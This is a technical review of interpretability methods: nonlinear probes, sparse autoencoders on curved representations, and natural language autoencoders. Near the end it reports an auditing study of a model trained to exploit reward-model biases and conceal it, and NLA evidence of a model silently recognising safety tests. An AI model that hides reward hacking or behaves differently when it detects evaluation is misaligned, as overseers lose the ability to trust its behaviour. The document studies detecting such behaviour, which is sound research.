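It has one coefficient $\alpha_i$ per labelled example, and $\tau$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This works well for the ring in two dimensions. In a layer with thousands of independent units, distances between examples are nearly equal, which weakens distance covariance and can also make the similarities uninformative.

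By comparison, a linear probe on a code of 100 units has only 101 parameters to fit using labels. The autoencoder's parameters are fitted to unlabelled activations, which the researcher can collect by the million. This helps when labels are scarce, for example because an expert has to read a long document to produce each one. But it helps only if the autoencoder keeps the property and happens to encode it in a form that a linear probe can read.

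With enough labels, probing the code loses its advantage over probing the activation directly. The code contains no information that the activation lacks, and a large enough MLP could reproduce the encoder and the probe together. For instance, *One axis and two features*, an entry in BlueDot's puzzle, needed only direct probes.

An autoencoder also adds nothing if its encoder is linear, as *Some additional SAE thoughts* points out for linear transformations in general. If a linear probe can already read the property from the activation, an autoencoder can at most reduce the number of labels needed, and it may lose the property.

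Sometimes the encoder's architecture is enough to let a linear probe read a property from the code, even without training. In the interval example, suppose the encoder has two ReLU units with random weights and no constant term. Half the time the weights have opposite signs, and a linear probe can then reconstruct $|x|$ from the two units. A researcher should therefore try the same probe on an untrained encoder before concluding that reconstruction training made a property readable.

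### A criterion for choosing nonlinear probes

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a rule for which nonlinear functions a probe should be allowed to use. The derivation starts from the fact that two networks can have different activations and still behave identically. For example, doubling a unit's value and halving the next layer's weights on that unit leaves the output unchanged.

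For the final layer, Lee and Kondor work out exactly how far the activations can differ. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the final activation for input $x$, and let $\Lambda$ be the matrix that converts it into output scores. Suppose a second network, with $\gamma_*$ and $\Lambda_*$, gives the same scores:

$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If $\Lambda_*$ has rank $d$, some matrix undoes it. Multiplying both sides by that matrix gives $\gamma_*(x) = M\gamma(x)$, where $M$ is invertible if $\Lambda$ also has rank $d$ and the activations $\gamma(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions. If the output step includes constants, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift $t$, so the second network's activations are $Mh + t$, an affine transformation of $h$.

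Lee and Kondor require a family of probes to be stable under these transformations. If the family contains a probe $f(h)$, it must also contain $f(Mh + t)$ for every invertible $M$ and every $t$. Otherwise, a researcher could find a property in one network and miss it in another that behaves identically. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list.

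They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree and the trivial family that contains only zero. Linear probes are the polynomials up to degree 1, and quadratic probes are those up to degree 2.

The lowest polynomial degree at which a probe can read a property measures how nonlinear its encoding is. When Lee and Kondor embedded XOR in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a quadratic probe had 1.000. They also constructed tasks on a circle that need a polynomial of degree $N$. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, probes of degree $N - 1$ performed at chance, while probes of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985 on new points.

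Determining whether a day is Monday, Wednesday or Friday, the question raised earlier, requires a polynomial of degree 3 in the plane of the circle. This is because the answer changes six times around the week, and a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can change sign at most $2\ell$ times around a circle.

MLP probes meet the stability requirement, because their first layer can absorb any affine transformation, but they are not shallow in Lee and Kondor's sense. Linear probes on a frozen autoencoder code are shallow, because their scores are weighted sums of a fixed list of functions (the code units and a constant), but this family of probes is generally not stable.

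Retraining the autoencoder on the transformed activations doesn't solve this, because squared error depends on scale. In the earlier example, a linear autoencoder with a one-number code kept $x_1$, which had a variance of 100, and lost $x_2$, which recorded "country" and had a variance of 1. Suppose a second network is the same except that $x_2$ is 20 times larger and the corresponding weight in the next layer is 20 times smaller. The variance of $x_2$ is now 400, so a retrained autoencoder keeps $x_2$ and loses $x_1$. The two networks behave identically, but "country" can be read from the autoencoder's code only for the second.

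This objection is strongest at the final layer, where the theorem applies. Lee and Kondor note that the middle layers may have other symmetries, which might permit other probes. A researcher who studies one network could also argue that the size of a signal in that network is informative. Lee and Kondor answer that choosing one network does not make its coordinates part of the information the network represents.

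Polynomial probes can also overfit. Lee and Kondor tested this on grammatical agreement. A verb agrees with its subject if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is XOR with the answer reversed. They applied 30 linear probes to the activations of a subject and a verb in three Pythia language models, then predicted agreement from the 60 resulting scores. A linear probe on the scores had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the model, and a full quadratic probe had 0.82 to 0.87. The full quadratic probe's AUC on its training data was at least 0.995, a sign of overfitting. A restricted quadratic probe, with a single product of two weighted sums plus linear terms, reached 0.90 to 0.96.

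The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the language model had never processed them together and its activations could not have recorded whether they agreed. The probe computed the agreement itself from separate information about each word. Even a very small nonlinear probe can therefore score well on a property the network never represented.

In another experiment, Lee and Kondor compared compression with and without labels. They generated pairs of artificial representations that shared an eight-dimensional signal, added irrelevant dimensions, and tested how well probes trained on one representation worked on the other after compression. With PCA, which uses no labels, accuracy fell from 0.996 to 0.573 as the number of irrelevant dimensions rose from 0 to 56. When they kept only the directions used by five probes trained on labels, accuracy was still 0.991. The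 second method also worked for a new concept that depended on those directions, but its accuracy was close to chance for one that did not.

### Probing reconstructed activations for human feedback

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that combined autoencoders with probes to measure how accurately language models learn the preferences in the feedback used to fine-tune them.

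In one task, the researchers fine-tuned three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). They selected the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most, trained sparse autoencoders on those layers' activations, and used the autoencoders' combined outputs as inputs to a linear regression.

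These outputs were the reconstructions $\hat h$, not the codes, but this makes little difference for a linear probe. The decoder was linear, so a linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the code. The autoencoders that supplied the probe's inputs had as many code units as the layer had units, so linear probes on the code and on the reconstruction could read exactly the same properties unless the decoder matrix was singular.

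The regression's training targets also came from the model. Marks and colleagues made sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The target for "great" was the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the target for "awful" was its own distance from "okay" with a minus sign. They then compared the regression's predictions for individual words with the VADER ratings.

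The agreement was weak. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for the three models. Even at the highest value, the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. It was better at separating positive from negative words, giving the correct sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones.

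For two other kinds of feedback, on helpful and harmless answers and on toxicity, the researchers used logistic regression only to distinguish positive from negative. Its accuracy was at least 99.8% in all four models tested. But in the data they plotted, the two classes differed mainly along the first principal component, which explained 97% of the variance. A property that dominates the variance like this is easy for an autoencoder to keep and for a linear probe to read.

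The study does not show that an autoencoder can reveal a property that a linear probe on the raw activations would miss. Its baseline for the word ratings was an untrained regression, not a probe on the raw activations. Marks and colleagues write that raw activations would also have supported their main claims, and that they used autoencoders to make it easier to see which features the probes relied on.

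To check those features, Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe them and pick out the ones related to positive sentiment. The selected features were active on 14% to 20% of the inputs for which the probes predicted strongly positive feedback, compared with 4% to 9% for the average feature. Removing the selected features lowered the average reward in two of the three models and left it unchanged in the third. Marks and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders can learn features that are absent from the activations, or that combine several features into one.

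## Sparse autoencoders and curved representations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has many more code units than the layer has units, but only a few code units are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite SAEs with 16 million code units for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. A code this large can separate many features that overlap in the layer, but the decoder still builds every reconstruction from fixed directions.

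### A threshold and a weighted sum

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations. For an activation $h$, the code and the reconstruction are

$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training minimises

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The second term penalises active code units, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The designer also limits the length of each column of $W_d$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder's weights.

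The only nonlinear step is $\sigma$. Each code unit computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder is linear. It multiplies each column of $W_d$ by the value of one code unit and adds the results. Two common variants change only the threshold and the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest code values and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active units instead of the sum of their values.

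The threshold can remove interference caused by superposition. For example, suppose a layer with two units stores three features along unit vectors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, spaced 120° apart, so that any two have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the weighted sums along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative values, which come only from interference, to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

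This works because the activation is a sum of fixed directions. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) explain that the mathematics of sparse coding requires such a linear mixture, and they tested for one in a vision transformer. The activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activation for a picture of both. Their statistical test used ten examples. An elephant is either in the picture or not, but a colour or a date can take many values, and a network may arrange those values along a curve.

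### A circle in three sparse codes

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied how SAEs represent curves. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from the shape of each active concept. If every shape is a straight ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape, which they call compact capture, shattering and dilution. A circle of radius 1 with the points $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ illustrates all three.

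In compact capture, the same few code units are active everywhere on the circle, and their directions span its plane. Two units are enough if the circle contributes to every activation. Code values cannot be negative, so the units can take the values $1 + \cos\varphi$ and $1 + \sin\varphi$, and the decoder's constant $b_d$ can subtract the 1 from each. If the circle contributes only to some activations, a third unit has to supply this offset instead.

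Compact capture describes the circle with only two units, but it does not help a linear probe. Both units stay above the ReLU threshold everywhere on the circle, so the code is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. For example, a linear probe on the code still cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

Shattering gives each part of the circle its own unit. Suppose eight units have directions 45° apart and a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the unit whose direction is nearest to the activation. If the activation is at an angle $\delta$ from that direction, the unit's value is $\cos\delta$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. The error averages 0.05 over the circle, so the FVE is 0.95.

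A linear probe can read much more from this code. Each unit marks one arc of the circle, and the probe can weight each arc separately, so it can detect a property even if arcs with and without it alternate. With one unit per day, it can detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" by adding three units. An SAE can therefore make a nonlinearly encoded property linearly readable by breaking the curve into pieces. Gupta and colleagues found the days of the week in seven separate clusters, so one unit per day would also describe those activations better than a continuous angle.

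In dilution, the units cover overlapping arcs of different widths. Several are active at each point, but no two of them can reconstruct the circle, even though it lies in a two-dimensional plane. Whether a linear probe succeeds depends on where the arcs begin and end. A researcher who looks at one unit at a time sees only fragments of the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where a unit labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve and a unit for extreme heat is active at the other.

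To see which case arises in training, Bhalla and colleagues generated artificial activations from 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They scaled the shapes to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of 128 dimensions. Every activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 code units and different values of $k$ on two million of these activations.

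A small $k$ produced shattering, an intermediate $k$ produced compact capture, and a large $k$ produced dilution. Dilution mixes traits of the other two but occurs at a larger $k$ than either. Bhalla and colleagues report the best capture near $k = 4$, although the units grouped most cleanly by shape when $k$ was between 8 and 16. The higher range is closer to the $k$ that full capture should need, since four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average.

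They also prove that compact capture follows from accurate reconstruction under two conditions. For a shape that lies in $n$ dimensions, some $n$ decoder directions must span that space, and every two directions in the whole decoder must overlap by less than $1/(2n-1)$. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. Directions 45° apart overlap by 0.71, so the theorem does not cover an SAE that has used spare units for the circle. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one that computes each code from scratch.

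Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in a language model. They trained five SAE designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected activations for prompts that varied one quantity, such as an age, a colour or a year. For each quantity, they added code units one at a time, choosing the most useful first. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of units exceeded the dimension of the shape. Among the units for years, most SAEs had some for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

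A researcher who wants the whole shape then has to find out which units belong together. Engels and colleagues had searched for groups of units with similar decoder directions, but units for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded whether each unit was on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

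$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i c_i s_i\Big).$$

Here $c_i$ accounts for how often a unit is active, and $J_{ij}$ for how strongly two units tend to be active together or exclude each other. Compact capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. Clusters of strongly coupled units recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias. They also revealed a curve that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The comparison with other grouping methods covered only three concepts and three units for each. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround until SAEs can represent curves directly.

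### What each design can isolate

Whether one code unit can isolate a concept depends on the region of activation space where that unit is active. *Projecting Assumptions* derives these regions by treating the encoder's thresholding step as a projection. ReLU projects the vector of weighted sums to the nearest point with no negative entries. TopK projects it to the nearest point with no negative entries and at most $k$ nonzero entries.

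A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, like a linear probe's positive predictions, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Whether a TopK unit is active depends on how its weighted sum compares with those of the other units. The region where it is active is a union of pyramid-shaped cones, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK keeps the same number of units for every activation, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more units for a circle than for a single direction.

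In the ring example, no single ReLU unit can isolate the inner circle, because each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that contains part of the inner circle also contains part of the outer circle. Four units together can reconstruct both circles exactly: $\max(h_1, 0)$, $\max(-h_1, 0)$, $\max(h_2, 0)$ and $\max(-h_2, 0)$. Their sum is $|h_1| + |h_2|$, which is at most 1.41 on the inner circle of radius 1 and at least 2 on the outer circle of radius 2. A linear probe on the whole code therefore separates the circles perfectly, but a researcher who checked the units one by one would miss the property.

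*Projecting Assumptions* reports that SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions, both in synthetic data and in real activations. It also introduces SpaDE, an SAE for concepts that need curved boundaries and differ in dimension, which found some of the concepts that other designs missed. But SpaDE may give up accuracy to do this. On the Llama activations, Bhalla and colleagues measured an explained variance of about 0.62 for SpaDE and at least 0.84 for the five standard designs.

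### The amortisation gap

Even if every feature is a direction, an SAE's encoder may fail to recover the features. It makes a single pass through one layer. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for each activation. If code values cannot be negative, as in an SAE, the problem is

$$\min_{z \ge 0} \; \tfrac12\|h - W_d z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

FISTA, a common algorithm for this, starts from $z = 0$ and repeatedly corrects the code and applies a threshold until it converges. An SAE *amortises* this work by using one trained encoder to approximate the answer for all activations. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the *amortisation gap*.

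The three directions at 120° show why there is a gap. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is $a_1 + a_2$ and the weighted sums along the three directions are ½, ½ and −1. The encoder outputs (½, ½, 0), which reconstructs only half the activation. The only code with no negative values and at most two active units that reproduces the activation exactly is (1, 1, 0). FISTA finds this code when restricted to nonnegative values, though the penalty shrinks it slightly.

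Other encoder weights would not solve the problem. To read the first feature correctly in combination with either of the others, its unit's weights $w$ must satisfy $w \cdot a_1 = 1$, $w \cdot a_2 = 0$ and $w \cdot a_3 = 0$. That is impossible because $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$, so the three products must sum to 0, not 1. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) prove more generally that an SAE's encoder cannot always infer the sparse code accurately, even when the inference problem is solvable.

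The gap can go unnoticed until features occur in new combinations. Suppose the training data never combine features 1 and 3. The unit for feature 1 can then use weights with $w \cdot a_1 = 1$, $w \cdot a_2 = 0$ and $w \cdot a_3 = -1$, which give exactly the correct value throughout the training data. When features 1 and 3 later occur together with strength 1, the weighted sum is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the unit fails to detect feature 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues demonstrate the same failure with three features in two dimensions. Even SAEs trained with the true feature values could not reconstruct the new combination, while sparse coding recovered all three features.

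In larger experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from 50 to 10,000 known features and withheld some combinations from training. The task was to tell whether one feature's strength exceeded 0.5. FISTA with the true directions was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of features, so the information was recoverable. When the directions were unknown, they used DL-FISTA, which alternates between inferring codes and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations, but with more features it was less accurate than the probe. SAE codes offered no consistent advantage over the activations for any number of features.

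More training data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, ten of them active, the average correlation between DL-FISTA's codes and the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested whether the encoder or the decoder caused the poor recovery. They kept a trained SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA, which barely improved recovery. The decoder's directions were substantially wrong, so even a good inference method was using the wrong features. They conclude that the main obstacle is learning the *dictionary*, the set of decoder directions. DL-FISTA also learned a poor dictionary with 5,000 features, where its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

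In their abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues contradict this conclusion. They attribute the failures to amortisation and claim that per-sample inference improves results substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The encoder-swap experiment in the full text supports the dictionary explanation, at least for the data tested. The two explanations are compatible in principle, since the encoder in the 120° example fails even with a perfect dictionary.

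The differences were small on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Across eight text-classification datasets, logistic regression averaged 95.8% accuracy on DL-FISTA codes, 95.6% on the raw activations and 94.6% on TopK SAE codes. No public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so this comparison does not test for the failure seen in the synthetic experiments.

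### Probes on sparse codes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE codes with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, using a larger benchmark of 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The questions included whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used last-token activations, mainly from Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

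Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five methods that use the activations directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs. To build an SAE probe for each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 code units whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For each dataset, they then chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on test data.

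With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The harder conditions gave similar results:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain from adding them |
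| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | 8 datasets with, for example, another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

For noisy labels and shifted inputs, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The SAE probe performed poorly on shifted inputs partly because some units tracked irrelevant details of the training texts. Keeping only the most relevant of eight units raised the AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another.

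A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objected that testing one fixed layer favours the ordinary probes. If a concept has its own direction only at some other layer, a probe on the activations can still combine many weak signals, while a probe on a few code units cannot. Someone replying agreed in principle but expected little difference.

These results are evidence against SAEs as a general replacement for probes. They are weaker evidence about nonlinearly encoded properties, because an average over 113 datasets can hide a few where an SAE helps. The way units were selected would not rule out such cases. In the interval example, $x$ has the same mean in both classes, but $\max(x, 0)$ has a mean of 0.25 with the property and 0.75 without it. A direct test would use properties that MLPs detect and linear probes miss, like "country" in BlueDot's classifier. Even if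 an SAE helped there, a researcher with labels could use the MLP instead.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE may also miss a property that is present in the activation, leaving it in the error $e = h - \hat h$. A linear regression from the activation to the error splits the error into a part it can predict and a remainder, called *nonlinear error*. If the SAE has no unit for some feature and other features interfere little with it, the regression can predict much of the resulting error.

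Curves produce nonlinear error. When eight units divide a circle into arcs, a linear regression explains only 5% of the error's variance, because the error depends on the position within each arc and repeats eight times around the circle. But features that are directions can also produce nonlinear error. In the 120° example, the error is zero when only one feature is active and half the activation when two are equally active. A linear map that gives zero for all three directions gives zero everywhere, so it predicts none of this error. Nonlinear error may therefore contain curved features, or only the encoder's errors on features that are directions.

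An SAE's reconstruction error affects the network's predictions. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee that replaced activations with SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size did. Claflin found a ratio of about 3 in OpenLLaMA 3B.

Claflin's explanation is that networks also encode how features combine, for example that "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". To capture this, he added a component that predicts the SAE's error from its code $z$. The component has a linear part and a part that uses products of code units. In each of 300 dimensions, the second part computes

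$$\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\, z_i z_j,$$

where $v_i$ is a learned number for code unit $i$. A linear decoder cannot form such products, and XOR requires one.

The complete addition reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281, but the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. The baseline was also weak, since it used only the 250 most active code units. Claflin reports a loss of 0.136 for the original SAE. If that loss is on the same scale as the reconstruction errors, the corrected reconstruction was still worse than the original SAE's.

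Training everything together gave a 41% lower reconstruction error than an SAE alone. The divergence in the model's predictions fell by 50.9% with the linear part, 8.6% with the products and 51.9% with both, so adding the products to the linear part gained only one percentage point. Claflin also changed one feature derived from the combinations and found that its effect on word choice depended on formality and emotion jointly ($p = 0.027$). He had picked that feature from 7,500 candidates for its sensitivity to both, so the result gives little indication of how common such combinations are.

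### Quadratic code units

Another approach puts the products in the encoder. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use code units that are quadratic functions of the activation, an approach that also appears in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). The simplest such unit multiplies two weighted sums:

$$z_i = (u_i \cdot h)(v_i \cdot h).$$

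A unit that adds a few of these products can respond to a curved shape as a whole. In the ring example, a single quadratic unit computes the sum of squares that separates the two circles. In BlueDot's classifier, a squared projection onto the food direction likewise predicted "country".

A linear probe on quadratic units is a polynomial of degree 2 in the activation, so it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days on the circle, because that requires degree 3. Purely quadratic units also give $h$ and $-h$ the same code, so no decoder can tell them apart unless the design adds linear terms or constants.

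Dooms and colleagues report that shapes with several dimensions are very common in language models and that units built for them consistently lower reconstruction error. They also found that autoencoders with different assumptions about geometry recovered the same subspace of the activations, even though their individual units differed. Bhalla and colleagues found that the units of ordinary SAEs also differed between designs, but the codes for points on a given shape matched closely. The subspace of a curve found in one autoencoder's code is therefore more likely than any single unit to reappear in another autoencoder.

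## Autoencoders that describe activations in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) encodes an activation as an English description instead of the numerical code a sparse autoencoder uses. To look for the property "the text names a country", a researcher can collect descriptions of many activations, have a language model mark which ones refer to a country, and compare those marks with the labels. Because a language model writes each description, the description can depend on the activation in a far more nonlinear way than a threshold on a weighted sum does.

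Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They trained NLAs for three of the company's language models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model, the network under study. The *verbalizer* is a full copy. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace this token's input embedding with the activation $h$, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$, which consists of four or five short passages and is under 500 tokens long. It receives one activation, from one token at one layer, and none of the original text.

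The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that produced the activation. Its input is the description, placed inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and constant then convert the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h = R(z)$.

If $V(z \mid h)$ is the probability that the verbalizer writes $z$ for the activation $h$, the loss is

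$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2 .$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, which discards some nonlinear information. In the ring example, both circles become the same circle, so no verbalizer could tell them apart. Scaling would discard less information about a ring that occupied two of a layer's thousands of dimensions, because it would preserve the ring's size relative to the rest of the activation.

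### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Starting from plain copies of the target model does not work, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation at its input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one by listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage was about 0.3 to 0.4.

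So the verbalizer first learns to write what another model guessed from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The next stage trains both parts on the reconstruction error. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through the words it picks. A small change to its weights changes the probability of each word, but the error of a given description stays the same. The gradient therefore has to go through the probabilities:

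$$\nabla_\phi L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V_\phi(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\;\nabla_\phi \log V_\phi(z \mid h)\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the verbalizer's weights. In practice, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and training compares them. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the last description more likely and the first one less likely. Nothing in this step checks whether a description is true.

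The loss also does not require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE rose. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to their values after the warm start.

The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for an NLA on the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

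### No test on a nonlinearly encoded property

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs "may in principle" reach nonlinearly stored information that linear probes and sparse autoencoders miss. They also warn that the verbalizer could make inferences of its own and so describe structure that the activation does not encode.

None of their experiments isolates a nonlinearly stored property, such as "country" in BlueDot's classifier, and checks whether the NLA's descriptions contain it.

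The closest thing is an auditing game in which NLAs did better than sparse autoencoders. An AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model on fabricated documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

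This is not evidence of nonlinear encoding. The sparse autoencoder in the comparison was trained only on generic text. Earlier auditing agents had succeeded with one trained on the same data as the target model, and earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias at the same layer. A weighted sum and a threshold could therefore read the concept once the autoencoder had been trained on suitable examples.

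### Informativeness and hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves, using five tasks for which they could say in advance what an activation should contain. For example, descriptions should reveal a user's gender or occupation if the context implies it. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

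A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores do not show that the descriptions contain anything beyond what a reader could infer from the text. The scores are still useful for comparing NLAs.

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together might also develop a private code, in which word choice carries information that a human reader would not notice. If so, rewording a description should make the reconstruction worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but shortening also removes content.

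Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA to safety tests, looking for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that these manipulations do not show that the model believes it is being tested, because an activation encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way.

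### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean history mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

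If false claims contribute nothing to reconstruction, the reconstructor could help to identify them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

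Anthropic itself advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding by another method. A single description that mentions a property is therefore weak evidence that the activation encodes it. Agreement between descriptions and labels over many activations would be stronger evidence.

### Changing a rhyme

One experiment tested whether an NLA description relates to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already referred to a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

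The researchers changed the description so that it referred to a mouse, with "habit" becoming "house" and "carrots" becoming "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

They then scaled this vector and added it to the model's activation at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

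Replacing the entire activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

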